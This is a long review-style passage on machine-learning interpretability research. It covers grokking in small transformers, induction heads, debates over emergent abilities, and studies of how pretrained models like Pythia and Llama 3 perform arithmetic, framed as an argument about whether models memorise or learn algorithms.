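The network that adds on five circles developed that method during training. It fitted its training pairs early on, but for thousands of steps afterwards it did badly on all the others. Then its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent within a short stretch of training. Researchers call such a late jump grokking. Grunewald's third premise is that rapid changes of this kind are hard to explain if a network only memorises, so what happens inside a network when its accuracy jumps bears on this premise.

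### The discovery

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported the effect in *Grokking*. They trained small transformers on part of a table of equations of the form *a* ∘ *b* = *c* and tested them on the missing entries. The operations included addition, subtraction and division modulo 97, several polynomials, and combining rearrangements of five objects. The networks had two layers and about 400,000 parameters, and received each number as an arbitrary symbol.

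In the best-known run, the network was trained on half of all the equations for division. It got nearly all of these right within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it hardly improved before step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to get nearly all of them right. Its loss on these held-out equations rose for most of the first 100,000 steps. Anyone who had stopped the run at step 100,000 would have had good reason to think that the network had memorised its examples and would never learn to solve the others.

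The length of the delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. Power and colleagues found that, for the rearrangements, when networks trained on about 25 to 30 per cent of the table, each cut of one per cent raised the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent. Five such cuts would make that time five to eight times as long. The time needed to fit the training data hardly changed. With larger training sets, accuracy on the training and held-out equations rose more or less together. On one polynomial, *x*³ + *xy*² + *y*, the networks memorised the training data but never generalised in the time allowed, even with 95 per cent of the table.

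### Steady progress under a flat curve

Test accuracy barely changes for a long time and then jumps, so the network seems to learn the algorithm all at once. Nanda and colleagues knew what the finished algorithm looked like, so they checked this by using two measures to look for traces of it earlier in training.

Restricted loss is the network's loss when its logits keep only the five key frequencies. It falls once the circle procedure starts to work, even if memorised answers still outweigh it in the full network. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when the logits keep everything except those five frequencies. The researchers expected memorised answers to spread thinly over all the frequencies, so removing five should barely raise the loss of a network that relies on memorisation, but should raise it much more for one that relies on the circles. When excluded loss rises, the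 network is therefore using the circles even for pairs it had memorised.

With these measures, Nanda and colleagues divided the run into three phases. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | rises | starts to fall | stays flat |
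| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

The algorithm took about 8,000 epochs to form, and the jump came after that, while weight decay was removing what remained of the memorised solution. The sum of the squared weights fell smoothly during circuit formation and sharply during cleanup. When the researchers kept only the key frequencies, the network could add unseen pairs much earlier in training than the full network could. Their four other networks went through the same phases. All had finished memorising by about epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times.

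Steady progress can produce a flat accuracy curve, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that, on one unseen pair, the memorised part of the network gives a wrong answer a 5-logit lead over the right one. The circle procedure gives the right answer a lead of 1 logit, later 2 and later 3, but the network's output is wrong each time. If the lead from the memorised part then shrinks to 2 logits, the output becomes correct. If this happens on most pairs at about the same time, accuracy jumps, although neither part of the network has changed abruptly.

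Researchers can compute both measures only after training, because they learn the key frequencies from the finished network. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this kind of research, this is typical of progress measures. Nanda and colleagues say their measures cannot predict when a jump will come.

### Why training favours the algorithm

By epoch 1,400 the network already gets its training pairs right, so it isn't obvious why it should change at all. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, start from the fact that the loss never quite reaches zero. A network that gets every training pair right can still lower its loss by making its logits larger, and so its answers more confident. Larger logits usually require larger weights, which weight decay penalises. The quantity that training reduces is

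total = loss + (α/2) × (sum of squared weights),

where α is the strength of the weight decay. If two circuits both fit the training pairs, training can reduce the total by strengthening the one that needs less weight for the same logits and weakening the other. Varma and colleagues call that circuit the more efficient one. Grokking occurs, on their account, when the general solution is more efficient than the memorised one but slower to learn.

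Which circuit is more efficient depends on the amount of data. A memorising circuit needs more weight for every pair it stores. The circle procedure gives the right answer for new pairs too, so it needs no more weight for 10,000 pairs than for 1,000. For a handful of pairs, memorising must need less weight. The two should need the same weight at some critical data size in between, and that size should not depend on how strong the weight decay is.

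To test the claim about weight size, Varma and colleagues needed networks that only memorised and networks that only added. They made pure memorisers by training networks on random answers, which follow no rule. They trained the adding networks on large amounts of real data and checked that nearly all of their output came from the circle procedure. As the data grew, the memorisers needed larger weights to reach the same logits, and the adding networks did not. The results varied a lot between runs, and some memorisers were more efficient than some of the adding networks.

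The account also predicts that a network that has learned the algorithm should go back to memorising if its training data shrink below the critical size. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. They trained networks on all 12,769 pairs, then continued training on a small subset of them. Below a certain subset size, accuracy on the remaining pairs fell to almost zero, while accuracy on the subset stayed perfect. The drop was sharp, and it came at the same size whatever the strength of the weight decay. The networks went back to memorising even though the algorithm got every pair in the subset right, because memorising so few pairs took smaller weights than the algorithm did. The researchers saw ungrokking on many other tasks too.

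Near the critical size, the two solutions should be evenly matched, and a network might learn a mixture of them. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs. At least six clearly ended with partial accuracy on unseen pairs, 83 per cent in one case. Another network stayed at about 55 per cent for ten million epochs before it reached 100 per cent. The account allowed for such cases but did not require them, so they support it less than ungrokking does.

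The critical size depends on where training starts, however. A network that started from random weights reached about 70 per cent accuracy with about 2,000 pairs, while networks that had already learned the algorithm fell to that level only at 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues call the concept oversimplified. Nanda and colleagues' networks for addition modulo 53, which had about 840 training pairs, never generalised at the usual weight decay but did when it was five times as strong. This is awkward for the view that the strength of weight decay affects only the speed of the change, though perhaps the first networks would have generalised with more training.

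Later work on other operations fits the general idea. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) relates the delay between memorising and generalising to how much larger a network's weights are at the first stage than at the second. Memorising multiplication took much larger weights than memorising addition, and the delay for multiplication was about 3.5 times as long.

### Grokking without weight decay

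The biggest gap in this account, as Varma and colleagues say, is that networks sometimes grok without weight decay. This happened in the famous division run, for which Power and colleagues had switched weight decay off to show how late generalisation can begin. Varma and colleagues suspect that something else in training can also favour efficient circuits, and they describe their explanation as incomplete rather than wrong. Other researchers have looked for causes that don't involve weight decay.

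Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, trained a small network on modular addition with no weight decay. It grokked while its weights grew, which an explanation based on shrinking weights cannot cover. They attribute the delay to a change in how the network learns. At first it is "lazy": its internal features stay almost as they were at the random start, and training only adjusts how the network combines them. In symbols,

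*f*(*w*, *x*) ≈ *f*(*w*₀, *x*) + ∇*f*(*w*₀, *x*) · (*w* − *w*₀),

where *f* is the output for input *x*, *w* the weights, *w*₀ their starting values and ∇*f* the rate at which the output changes with each weight. This can be enough to fit the training data. Only later, in the "rich" phase, do the features themselves change to suit the task.

Kumar and colleagues could control the delay by changing one number, which multiplies the network's output. A large value keeps the network lazy for longer and lengthens the delay, and a small value removes the delay. This also worked on the one-layer transformer that Nanda's team had used. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023) supports the idea with a mathematical analysis of the early and late phases of training.

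If this is right, the early network may not be quite the lookup table it appears to be. In the extreme case, a lazy network answers by adding up contributions from its training examples, each weighted by how similar the example is to the new input. This is close to the blending version of the lookup-table view. Such a network fails on unseen sums because similarity measured by random features has little to do with addition.

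Rounding error is a more mundane cause. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) point out that once a network gets all its training pairs right, it can reduce its loss by scaling up every logit, which changes none of its answers. They found that the training updates came to point largely in this direction, which explains the delay. Eventually the right answer's logit is so far above the others that rounding drops their terms from the sum of exponentials used to turn logits into probabilities. The loss becomes exactly zero, the corrections for the right answers vanish, and learning stops.

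Two experiments by Prieto and colleagues support this explanation. When they replaced the exponential with a function that grows more slowly, networks that had been stuck at chance grokked without weight decay, again while their weights grew. When they removed the part of each update that only rescales the weights, the networks generalised without delay. On this view, weight decay helps mainly because it counteracts the rescaling.

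In *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, Hwang and Park (2026) focus on what the network learns between memorising and generalising. Addition obeys two laws, *x* + *y* = *y* + *x* and (*x* + *y*) + *z* = *x* + (*y* + *z*). They measured how far a network's predictions broke these laws in 20 runs for each task. The runs that reached perfect test accuracy were those in which the violations fell below a certain level, though the cutoff was not exact. In their account, the orderly arrangement of the numbers comes last, and weight decay mostly helps with that last step.

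The threshold is weaker evidence than it looks, because any network that confidently gets every sum right also obeys both laws. Hwang and Park also added a penalty for breaking the laws, which made networks generalise up to 100 times sooner. This is better evidence, although the penalty also gives the network information about addition that the training pairs supply only indirectly. A lookup table can also use the first law. If it ignored the order of the two numbers, it would get about 30 per cent of Nanda's test pairs right, because the training data contained those pairs in reverse order. Consistent with this, *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) finds that the share of sums covered, counting 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 as one, is more informative than the raw number of training pairs.

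These explanations conflict less than the disagreements between the papers suggest. The efficiency account mainly addresses which solution the network ends up with, while the accounts based on the lazy phase and growing logits address why it takes so long to get there. Only the strong claim that grokking *requires* the weights to shrink is clearly false.

### When the delay disappears

The networks of Nanda and colleagues grokked only with some form of regularisation, meaning weight decay or another technique that makes a network less likely to merely fit its examples. Without it, excluded loss never rose, so the circle procedure apparently did not form. Dropout, which switches off neurons at random during training, could replace weight decay, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights could not. Prieto and colleagues suggest that this can be reconciled with the division run because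 regularisation matters less when there are more data, and Power and colleagues had used half the table rather than 30 per cent.

Whether generalisation is delayed also depends on the amount of training data. Nanda and colleagues found that their networks generalised immediately when trained on 60 per cent of the pairs or more. Networks trained on 30 to 50 per cent grokked, and those trained on 10 or 20 per cent had not done so after 40,000 epochs. They might have grokked with longer training, since one of the networks that Varma and colleagues trained on 12 per cent of the pairs reached full accuracy after about 18 million epochs.

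Whether grokking occurs can also depend on how the numbers are represented. Prieto and colleagues normally represented each number as a list of 113 digits, all 0 except for a single 1. When they instead gave each number a random code of 14 binary digits, the examples became harder to memorise, and accuracy on training and test pairs rose together. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) reports that restricting the network's design to suit modular addition can also remove the delay between training and test accuracy. A network can therefore learn an algorithm without grokking.

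### What a jump is evidence of

A jump in accuracy is generally an unreliable sign that a model has stopped memorising, though that reading is fair for epochs 9,400 to 14,000 in one network.

Nanda and colleagues also trained networks on fresh random examples at every step, so that there was almost nothing to memorise. A network learning to add five-digit numbers still improved in bursts, as it learned to produce one digit of the answer after another. These jumps cannot have come from the removal of memorised answers. In an even simpler task, the network saw a sequence of tokens numbered from 0 to 19, exactly one of which was 10 or higher, and had to output that one. Ten rules are enough for this, one for each possible answer, which amounts to a table with ten rows. The loss still fell suddenly, and when the researchers limited the network to 512 examples, it grokked. (The ten rules work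 for every such sequence, so together they also count as an algorithm, though not one that would impress a critic of language models.)

A simulation by Varma and colleagues produced a typical grokking curve, with a long delay and a late drop in test loss, even though nothing in it could calculate answers. It contained two ready-made lookup tables. One had the right answers for both training and test inputs, and the other had right answers for the training inputs and wrong ones for the test inputs. Training could only adjust how strongly each table influenced the output. The grokking curve appeared when the fully correct table needed less weight than the other but gained strength more slowly.

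Networks can also learn an algorithm without a late jump in accuracy. The networks that saw at least 60 per cent of the pairs generalised at once, and Nanda and colleagues found the same circle procedure in them. A network that learns an algorithm may also keep memorising. Some of Varma's networks ended up with a mixture of the two, and *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) cites earlier work in which memorising and generalising parts existed side by side in one network.

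High accuracy on unseen pairs refutes the literal version of the lookup-table view for these networks. It would do so equally if it had risen gradually, so the suddenness of the jump adds nothing to the case. The curve is weaker evidence against the blending and narrow-rules versions, since a good enough mixture of examples or a large enough set of rules could also produce high accuracy.

The history of a single network is also a reason not to ask whether transformers in general are tables or algorithms. The same network can behave like a table at epoch 1,400, contain a hidden algorithm at epoch 9,000, add perfectly at epoch 14,000, and return to memorising if someone removes most of its data. Even calling it a table at epoch 1,400 describes only its behaviour, because Varma and colleagues say they do not understand how the memorising circuit works. In 2022, Power and colleagues had the curve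 showing the jump in accuracy and a picture in which the numbers of a modular-addition network formed a circle, but they could not tell from either what procedure the network was using.

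## Whether language models go through the same transition

*Against LLM reductionism* gives two examples to support Grunewald's third premise, that language models themselves go through phase transitions. In the first, language models abruptly became better during training at using their prompts. In the second, large models succeeded at tasks on which smaller models had scored close to zero. These tasks came from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. The first example follows single models through training, as the curves for modular addition do. The second compares finished models of different sizes, so it doesn't show any one network going through a transition.

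### Copying from the prompt

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied 34 transformers at many points in their training, focusing on a circuit of two attention heads that continues repeated patterns. If token A was followed by token B earlier in the prompt, the circuit makes B more likely as the next token when A appears again. The first head copies information about each token into the position after it. The second, called an induction head, is in a later layer. It attends to a position whose preceding token matches the current one and raises the logit of the token at that position.

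The opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book mentions the Dursleys several times. Once a model has this circuit, it becomes much better at predicting "leys" after "The Durs". It also makes a new kind of mistake. "Mrs Dursley" appears twice before the text introduces Mrs Potter, and at that point the model wrongly predicts "Dursley" again.

Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads using repeated sequences of random tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10^117 possible sequences of 25 tokens, so the training data almost certainly contained none of the ones in the test. Induction heads can still continue these sequences, which they could not do by retrieving a training pair. The literal version of the lookup-table view is therefore false for any model that has induction heads.

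An induction head does look something up, though. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token in the prompt and returns the token that followed it. The weights supply only the search method, which works for any tokens A and B, whereas the critics' claim was about a store of training text. The other versions of their view are less affected. Olsson and colleagues suggest that similar heads in large models also match tokens that only resemble the current one, which would be a way of blending examples from the prompt. The circuit also has practical limits. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) finds 13 to 15 induction heads in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters, but these models copy less accurately as the distance between the repeats grows.

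Olsson and colleagues measured how much their models gained from context by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a text with the loss on the 50th. Early in training the difference was less than 0.15. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training it rose to about 0.4 and stayed there in models of very different sizes. A difference of 0.4 means that the right token typically gets about one and a half times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models showed neither change, as one would expect if the circuit needs heads in two layers.

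The timing alone doesn't prove that the heads caused the improvement, so the researchers altered the architecture to let a single head match on the preceding token. One-layer models then improved too, and deeper models improved earlier than before. The researchers also removed the induction heads from small models without MLPs, and almost all of the gain from context disappeared. They did not run this second test on their largest models, for which they had only about 15 training snapshots. They also concede that some other change, such as learning to combine layers in general, might have produced both the heads and the improvement.

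Later experiments support the causal reading. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a minimal transformer using 19 adjustable quantities and finds that the three that make up an induction head drive the fall in loss. Training only those three produces much the same loss curve. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) studies a small transformer that at first chose at random between the two labels in its prompt, then suddenly reached 99.99 per cent accuracy as its induction heads formed. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* tests a large language model on continuing a random walk through a network of linked words. Removing the heads of the induction circuit harmed performance much more than removing random heads.

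Language models go through at least one phase transition, the formation of induction heads, which gives them a procedure that works on sequences they have never seen. But this transition isn't grokking. The circle network improved only on the held-out pairs, after it had already fitted its training pairs. Large language models form induction heads in roughly the first one or two per cent of training, when they are still far from fitting their data, and their training loss also falls faster at that point.

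### Jumps in benchmark scores

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. One of its examples is a BIG-bench test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero, and the score rose sharply at 13 billion. For Google's LaMDA models, the rise came at 68 billion.

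Grunewald thinks such jumps occur particularly on tasks that don't seem to rely on memorised knowledge, above all arithmetic. But tests of knowledge show them too. In *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, Wei lists 67 BIG-bench tasks and 51 from a benchmark of examination subjects. Only two of the BIG-bench tasks, "modified arithmetic" and "hindu knowledge", became possible for GPT-3 at 13 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues suggest that more parameters may help with knowledge questions by letting a model memorise more. If so, a jump in performance as models grow can reflect a larger lookup table.

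The jump may also come from the scoring. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, point out that most of these tests give no credit for answers that are nearly right. If a model gets each token of an answer right with probability *p*, and the answer has *L* tokens, the chance that the whole answer is right is about

accuracy ≈ *p*^*L*.

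Suppose five models, each ten times larger than the one before, give five-digit answers with one token per digit, and the chance of getting a digit right rises by 20 percentage points from each model to the next. These figures are made up, but the last column follows from the formula.

| Model | Chance that a digit is right | Wrong digits per answer | Chance that all five are right |
|---|---|---|---|
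| 1 | 15% | 4.25 | 0.008% |
| 2 | 35% | 3.25 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 55% | 2.25 | 5% |
| 4 | 75% | 1.25 | 24% |
| 5 | 95% | 0.25 | 77% |

The number of wrong digits follows a straight line, but the share of perfect answers barely rises for two steps and then jumps. On a test of 100 sums, the first two models would probably both score zero and so appear unable to add. The formula assumes that mistakes in different digits are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that this is untrue (a missed carry, for example, can spoil more than one digit), but they needed the formula only to predict the general shape of the curve.

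They then tested four models of the GPT-3 family on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted only exact matches, accuracy on longer answers jumped as the models got larger. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens they would have to change, add or delete to correct them, performance improved smoothly with size. They also added more test questions and found that even the smallest models got more answers exactly right than expected by chance. Across BIG-bench, more than 92 per cent of the claimed jumps appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and a multiple-choice grade that gives 1 or 0.

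This changes how to read Grunewald's suggestion that some tasks allow no partial success. Addition does allow it, because a model can get four digits out of five right, but the test gave no credit for those four.

Schaeffer and colleagues don't deny that real jumps could exist, and others think they have found some. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), a reply, scores models on two sets of exam questions by the probability they give to the right choice, which can rise gradually. Performance still stayed flat until the model's loss in pretraining, the main stage of training on text, fell below a certain level, and then began to improve. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also argues that some tasks show jumps under any scoring rule, including tasks on the chemical elements and on translation between French and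 English. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports breaks at the same point in training on several continuous measures, such as the range of vocabulary. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still described the suddenness of these abilities as contested in October 2026.

But even a real jump with size needn't mean that the larger model has discovered an algorithm. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, offer an explanation based on competition for space. They analyse a simple network that has to learn many tasks at once and has room for only *N* features, the patterns in the input that it uses to make its predictions. The usefulness of a feature is

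*u* = π × λ,

where π is the share of the training data that comes from its task and λ measures how much the feature contributes to that task. The best network keeps the *N* most useful features and drops the rest.

For example, suppose a common task makes up 92 per cent of the data and has features with strengths 1, 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16. Their usefulness is 0.92, 0.23, 0.102 and 0.058. A rare task makes up the other 8 per cent and has one feature of strength 1, with a usefulness of 0.08. A network with room for three features uses all of them on the common task and learns nothing about the rare one. Adding room for just one more feature takes its performance on the rare task from nothing to perfect.

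Huang and colleagues found that training can also keep a small network from learning a rare task, because updates for the common tasks erase what it has just learned about the rare one before the next example arrives. A larger network keeps enough to build on. They found the same pattern when they mixed entirely new tasks into the training text of language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Only the larger models learned the rare and complex tasks. Some of what those models learned may well have been algorithms, but the explanation would hold equally well if they had learned only narrow rules.

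### Searches for grokking in pretraining

Grokking requires a long period in which a network fits its training data but fails on everything else. Nanda's network trained on the same set of about 3,830 pairs thousands of times. A language model trains on most of its text only once or a few times, so it seldom goes through such a period. The first time a model processes a passage, its loss is in effect a test on new text. A low loss then cannot come from having stored the passage, unless the model has already trained on a copy.

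One response is to set up the conditions for grokking deliberately, using real text. Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, trained one-layer transformers to classify film reviews from the website IMDB. They made the starting weights ten times larger than usual and used weak weight decay. On their account, the weights have to shrink from their starting size *w*₀ to a size *w*\* at which the network generalises, and this takes a time of about

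*t* ≈ ln(*w*₀/*w*\*) / γ,

where γ is the rate of decay. Large starting weights and slow decay therefore both lengthen the delay. The network soon classified all its training reviews correctly while doing no better than chance on new ones. After about 350,000 steps, its accuracy on new reviews jumped from 50 to about 87 per cent.

Zhu and colleagues also found a critical amount of data, below which the network generalised only weakly. The change around this point was more gradual than for modular addition. With Yelp reviews, they had to discard 90 per cent of the data to get a clear delay between memorising and generalising, because with more data the two happened at about the same time. They conjecture that large language models also grok, but too quickly for anyone to notice.

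Their experiment shows that grokking can occur with natural language, but the networks were classifiers, and the researchers had chosen settings that slow generalisation. The networks also wouldn't need an algorithm to reach 87 per cent accuracy. A bag of heuristics, such as a list of words like "dreadful" and "superb" that each shift the result slightly, might achieve much of that accuracy.

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, studied ten snapshots from the pretraining of OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters. In each of four areas (mathematics, code, common sense and a specialist scientific subject), they tracked the loss on 10,000 samples of training text and the accuracy on 10,000 benchmark questions. They counted a sample as memorised from the point when its loss became low and stayed close to its final value.

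Li and colleagues found no single moment at which the model switched from memorising to generalising. Different training samples reached a low loss at different times. Benchmark performance began to improve steadily only after many samples had done so, and this happened later for mathematics and code than for common sense. They then paired groups of training samples with groups of similar questions. In each mathematics pair they show, accuracy on the questions rose well after the loss on the training samples had levelled off, a pattern they call local grokking.

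"Memorised" has an unusual meaning here. Li and colleagues acknowledge that, with a single pass through the data, the loss on a sample may become low before the model has seen it, and that earlier studies might have called this generalisation. The shape of their curves also partly results from how they chose the groups. If they group training samples whose loss settled at a given step, the group's loss must be flat afterwards. If they group questions that the model answered consistently from a given step, the group must show a rise at that step. The delay between the loss settling and the rise is more informative, although it depends on which groups they paired.

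Another objection concerns how Li and colleagues measured generalisation. Before each benchmark test, they fine-tuned the snapshot, giving it extra training so that it could follow instructions. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, argue that this leaves it unclear whether the late improvement came from pretraining alone. For example, later snapshots might respond better to fine-tuning. Li and colleagues kept the fine-tuning light and report that varying its extent made little difference, which makes this concern less serious but doesn't rule it out.

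They also tracked each sample's route through the model. OLMoE divides its MLP layers into many parts, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. After the loss on a group of samples had levelled off, the routes of different samples became more alike, and this correlated closely with better benchmark scores. The model was evidently still changing in ways that didn't show up in its training loss. We would expect samples to share more of their routes if a general procedure were replacing separate answers, but we can't tell what the experts compute just from which ones a sample uses.

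*Language Models "Grok" to Copy* (2024) makes a similar claim about copying from the prompt. Its evidence is that the training loss stabilises after about 5 billion tokens, while the ability to copy is still developing. But a stable loss can still be well above zero, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the model has memorised its data.

Muckatira and colleagues avoided fine-tuning and came closer to a proper split between training and test examples. They trained small language models, with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters, on about 200 million tokens of web text and tested them every 100 steps. Each test item was a pair of sentences such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". A model passed if it gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50 per cent. They then searched the training text for the phrase that carries the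 grammatical contrast, here "this sketch" or "this sketches", and compared accuracy on items whose phrases appeared there word for word with accuracy on the rest.

For five grammatical patterns, the models reached 80 per cent accuracy on the exposed items first. In the 60-million-parameter model, which was trained three times, the unexposed items reached that level 100 to 900 steps later. Random divisions of the items into groups of the same sizes generally produced no such delay. To rule out an effect of pass-or-fail scoring, the researchers also measured the difference in log probability between the two sentences. For most patterns, this difference grew over the same period as accuracy.

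This is the best evidence so far of something like grokking in ordinary pretraining, but it comes from only five of the 67 patterns in the benchmark. Muckatira and colleagues dropped 19 because the models learned them too early, 27 because the models never learned them well enough, and others because they did not suit the method. Of the six that remained, one showed no delay. The random divisions matched the groups in size but not in how common their words were, and phrases that occur in web text probably contain more common words. An item counted as exposed even if its phrase first appeared near the end of training, after the model might already have got it right.

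As Muckatira and colleagues say, the training data may have included many other sentences in which "this" was followed by a singular noun, so "unexposed" does not mean that the rule was new to the model. One would expect the delay if a model first stored phrases and later learned the rule behind them, but it would also appear if the model learned a separate rule for each noun, starting with the common ones.

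### Gradual growth behind an abrupt score

The table of five-digit answers can also describe a model that gradually accumulates narrow rules. Suppose an answer is right only when the model has all five of the separate rules it requires, and successive models have 15, 35, 55, 75 and 95 per cent of the rules they need. Correct answers then rise from almost none to 77 per cent, even though the number of rules grows by the same amount each time. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a related hypothesis, due to Michaud and others, that networks learn many separate skills and can do a task once they have all the skills it requires. On this view, a bag of heuristics would produce a jump in accuracy.

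An algorithm can also form gradually, as the circle procedure did, so the shape of a language model's training curve can't show whether the model has learned an algorithm or a lookup table. Induction heads are good evidence of a general procedure because researchers know what they compute. Researchers have also studied how pretrained models, including Pythia, do arithmetic. In Pythia, the rules involved developed gradually.

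## How pretrained language models add

Two research teams each examined the internals of Pythia, GPT-J and a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters to see how they do arithmetic. The teams reached opposite conclusions: one that the models combine many narrow rules and have no algorithm, the other that they use a form of the circle procedure known from small networks.

Both teams had the models answer problems such as "226 − 68 =" in the next token, without writing out any working. These models have a separate token for every whole number up to a limit (999 in Llama 3), so "158" is a single symbol that doesn't show that the number ends in 8. Schoolbook addition works on digits, so such a model can't apply it directly. It has to learn from text how its number tokens relate to one another. The small network likewise had to learn how its 113 number tokens relate.

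### A circuit made of narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied GPT-J, Pythia and two sizes of Llama 3, without training them further on arithmetic. They first looked for the circuit that does the arithmetic by running a model on a problem it could solve, such as 226 − 68, and replacing the output of one attention head or MLP layer with its output on another problem, such as 21 + 17. If this made the right answer much less likely, or the other problem's answer much more likely, the component mattered. Very few attention heads mattered, and those few copy information about the numbers and the operator to the last position, the equals sign. There, MLP layers in the second half of the model produce the answer.

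To check the circuit, the researchers replaced the output of every component outside it with that component's average over all the arithmetic problems. They then divided the right answer's logit by the highest logit of any token. If NL is this ratio, the circuit's score is

*F* = (NL(circuit) − NL(nothing)) / (NL(whole model) − NL(nothing)),

where "nothing" means that every component has its average value. The score averaged 0.96 over addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, so Nikankin and colleagues write that the circuit accounts for 96 per cent of the model's performance. This doesn't mean that the circuit alone gets 96 per cent of the problems right. If the right answer has a logit of 19 and a wrong one has 20, NL is still 0.95, although the output is wrong.

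About 200 neurons in each of these MLP layers, or roughly 1.5 per cent, are enough for each operation. In the smaller Llama model, that is 3,200 neurons over 16 layers, and about 45 per cent of the neurons important for one operation serve only that operation.

To find out what the neurons do, the researchers used a description that Geva and colleagues proposed in 2021, of an MLP layer as a key-value memory. Each neuron has a key, which is a list of weights that it compares with the input, and a value, which is a list of numbers that it adds to the output. If *h*ₙ is how strongly neuron *n* responds and *v*ₙ is its value, then

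output = Σₙ *h*ₙ*v*ₙ.

Geva and colleagues found keys that respond to particular topics or word sequences, with values that favour suitable next words. This resembles a lookup table, except that many keys match to different degrees and the layer adds up their values, instead of returning the value of a single matching key. Because the formula holds for any MLP layer, including the one in the network that adds on five circles, it can't show whether a model looks up its answers. That depends on what the keys respond to and what the values contain.

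In Llama 3, one neuron in layer 24 responds strongly to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68 = 158. Such neurons raise the logits of the numbers in their range. Others respond to a remainder or a pattern of digits. Some respond to only one of the two numbers, for instance when it is even, and often pass that information to later layers without favouring any answer themselves. Each neuron raises the right answer's logit only slightly. The table shows how three rules could single out 158. The first is the layer 24 neuron's rule, and the other two are hypothetical examples of kinds that the researchers found.

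| Candidate | From 150 to 180 | Ends in 8 | From 140 to 160 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 157 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

An automatic test matched 91 per cent of the 3,200 neurons to at least one type of rule. The test is fairly lenient because it counts a match when the problems that activate a neuron most overlap by more than 60 per cent with the problems that the rule covers. The researchers also drew up the types after looking at the neurons, and acknowledge that this may impose human categories on the model.

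Two ablation experiments provide better evidence that these rules produce the answers. In one, Nikankin and colleagues switched off one type of neuron at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, on problems covered by that type's rule, and by less on other problems. They say it didn't fall further on the covered problems because some neurons don't respond to every problem their rule covers, and because other rules still support the right answer.

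The other experiment went problem by problem. The researchers worked out from the numbers which rules should apply and switched off the neurons that fitted those rules best. This did much more damage than switching off equally many neurons whose rules didn't apply, so they could predict which neurons a given problem depends on. A store of separate answers would have no use for a neuron that covers every result from 150 to 180. It would also have to be large, since there are 501,501 sums of two whole numbers with a total of at most 1,000, and the addition circuit has 3,200 neurons. (Neurons can store more in combination than singly, so this comparison is only suggestive.)

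Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama 3 gets wrong with 50 that it gets right. On average, more rules applied to the problems it gets wrong, although they had suspected that too few did. The neurons together raised the right answer's logit less on those problems, but the difference is small and probably explains only part of the errors.

The researchers also tracked Pythia's rules through training, using snapshots from step 23,000 to the last step, 143,000. The finished model's rules accumulated gradually. At each snapshot, rules that lasted to the end accounted for an average of 79 per cent of the rules' total contribution. Switching off the 25 neurons per layer that best suited a problem reduced accuracy to nearly zero at every snapshot. Nothing suggests that the rules replaced an earlier mechanism in the way that the circle procedure replaced memorised answers in the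 small network. But the study started from the earliest snapshot at which Pythia was good at arithmetic, so it would have missed a lookup table that the model used and dropped before then.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a bag of heuristics rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. Their example of a robust algorithm is the column arithmetic children learn. The heuristics could still together form a different kind of general procedure, which is roughly what the other team claims to have found.

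### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. They gave GPT-J, Pythia and Llama 3.1 all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia 77.2 per cent and Llama 98.0 per cent.

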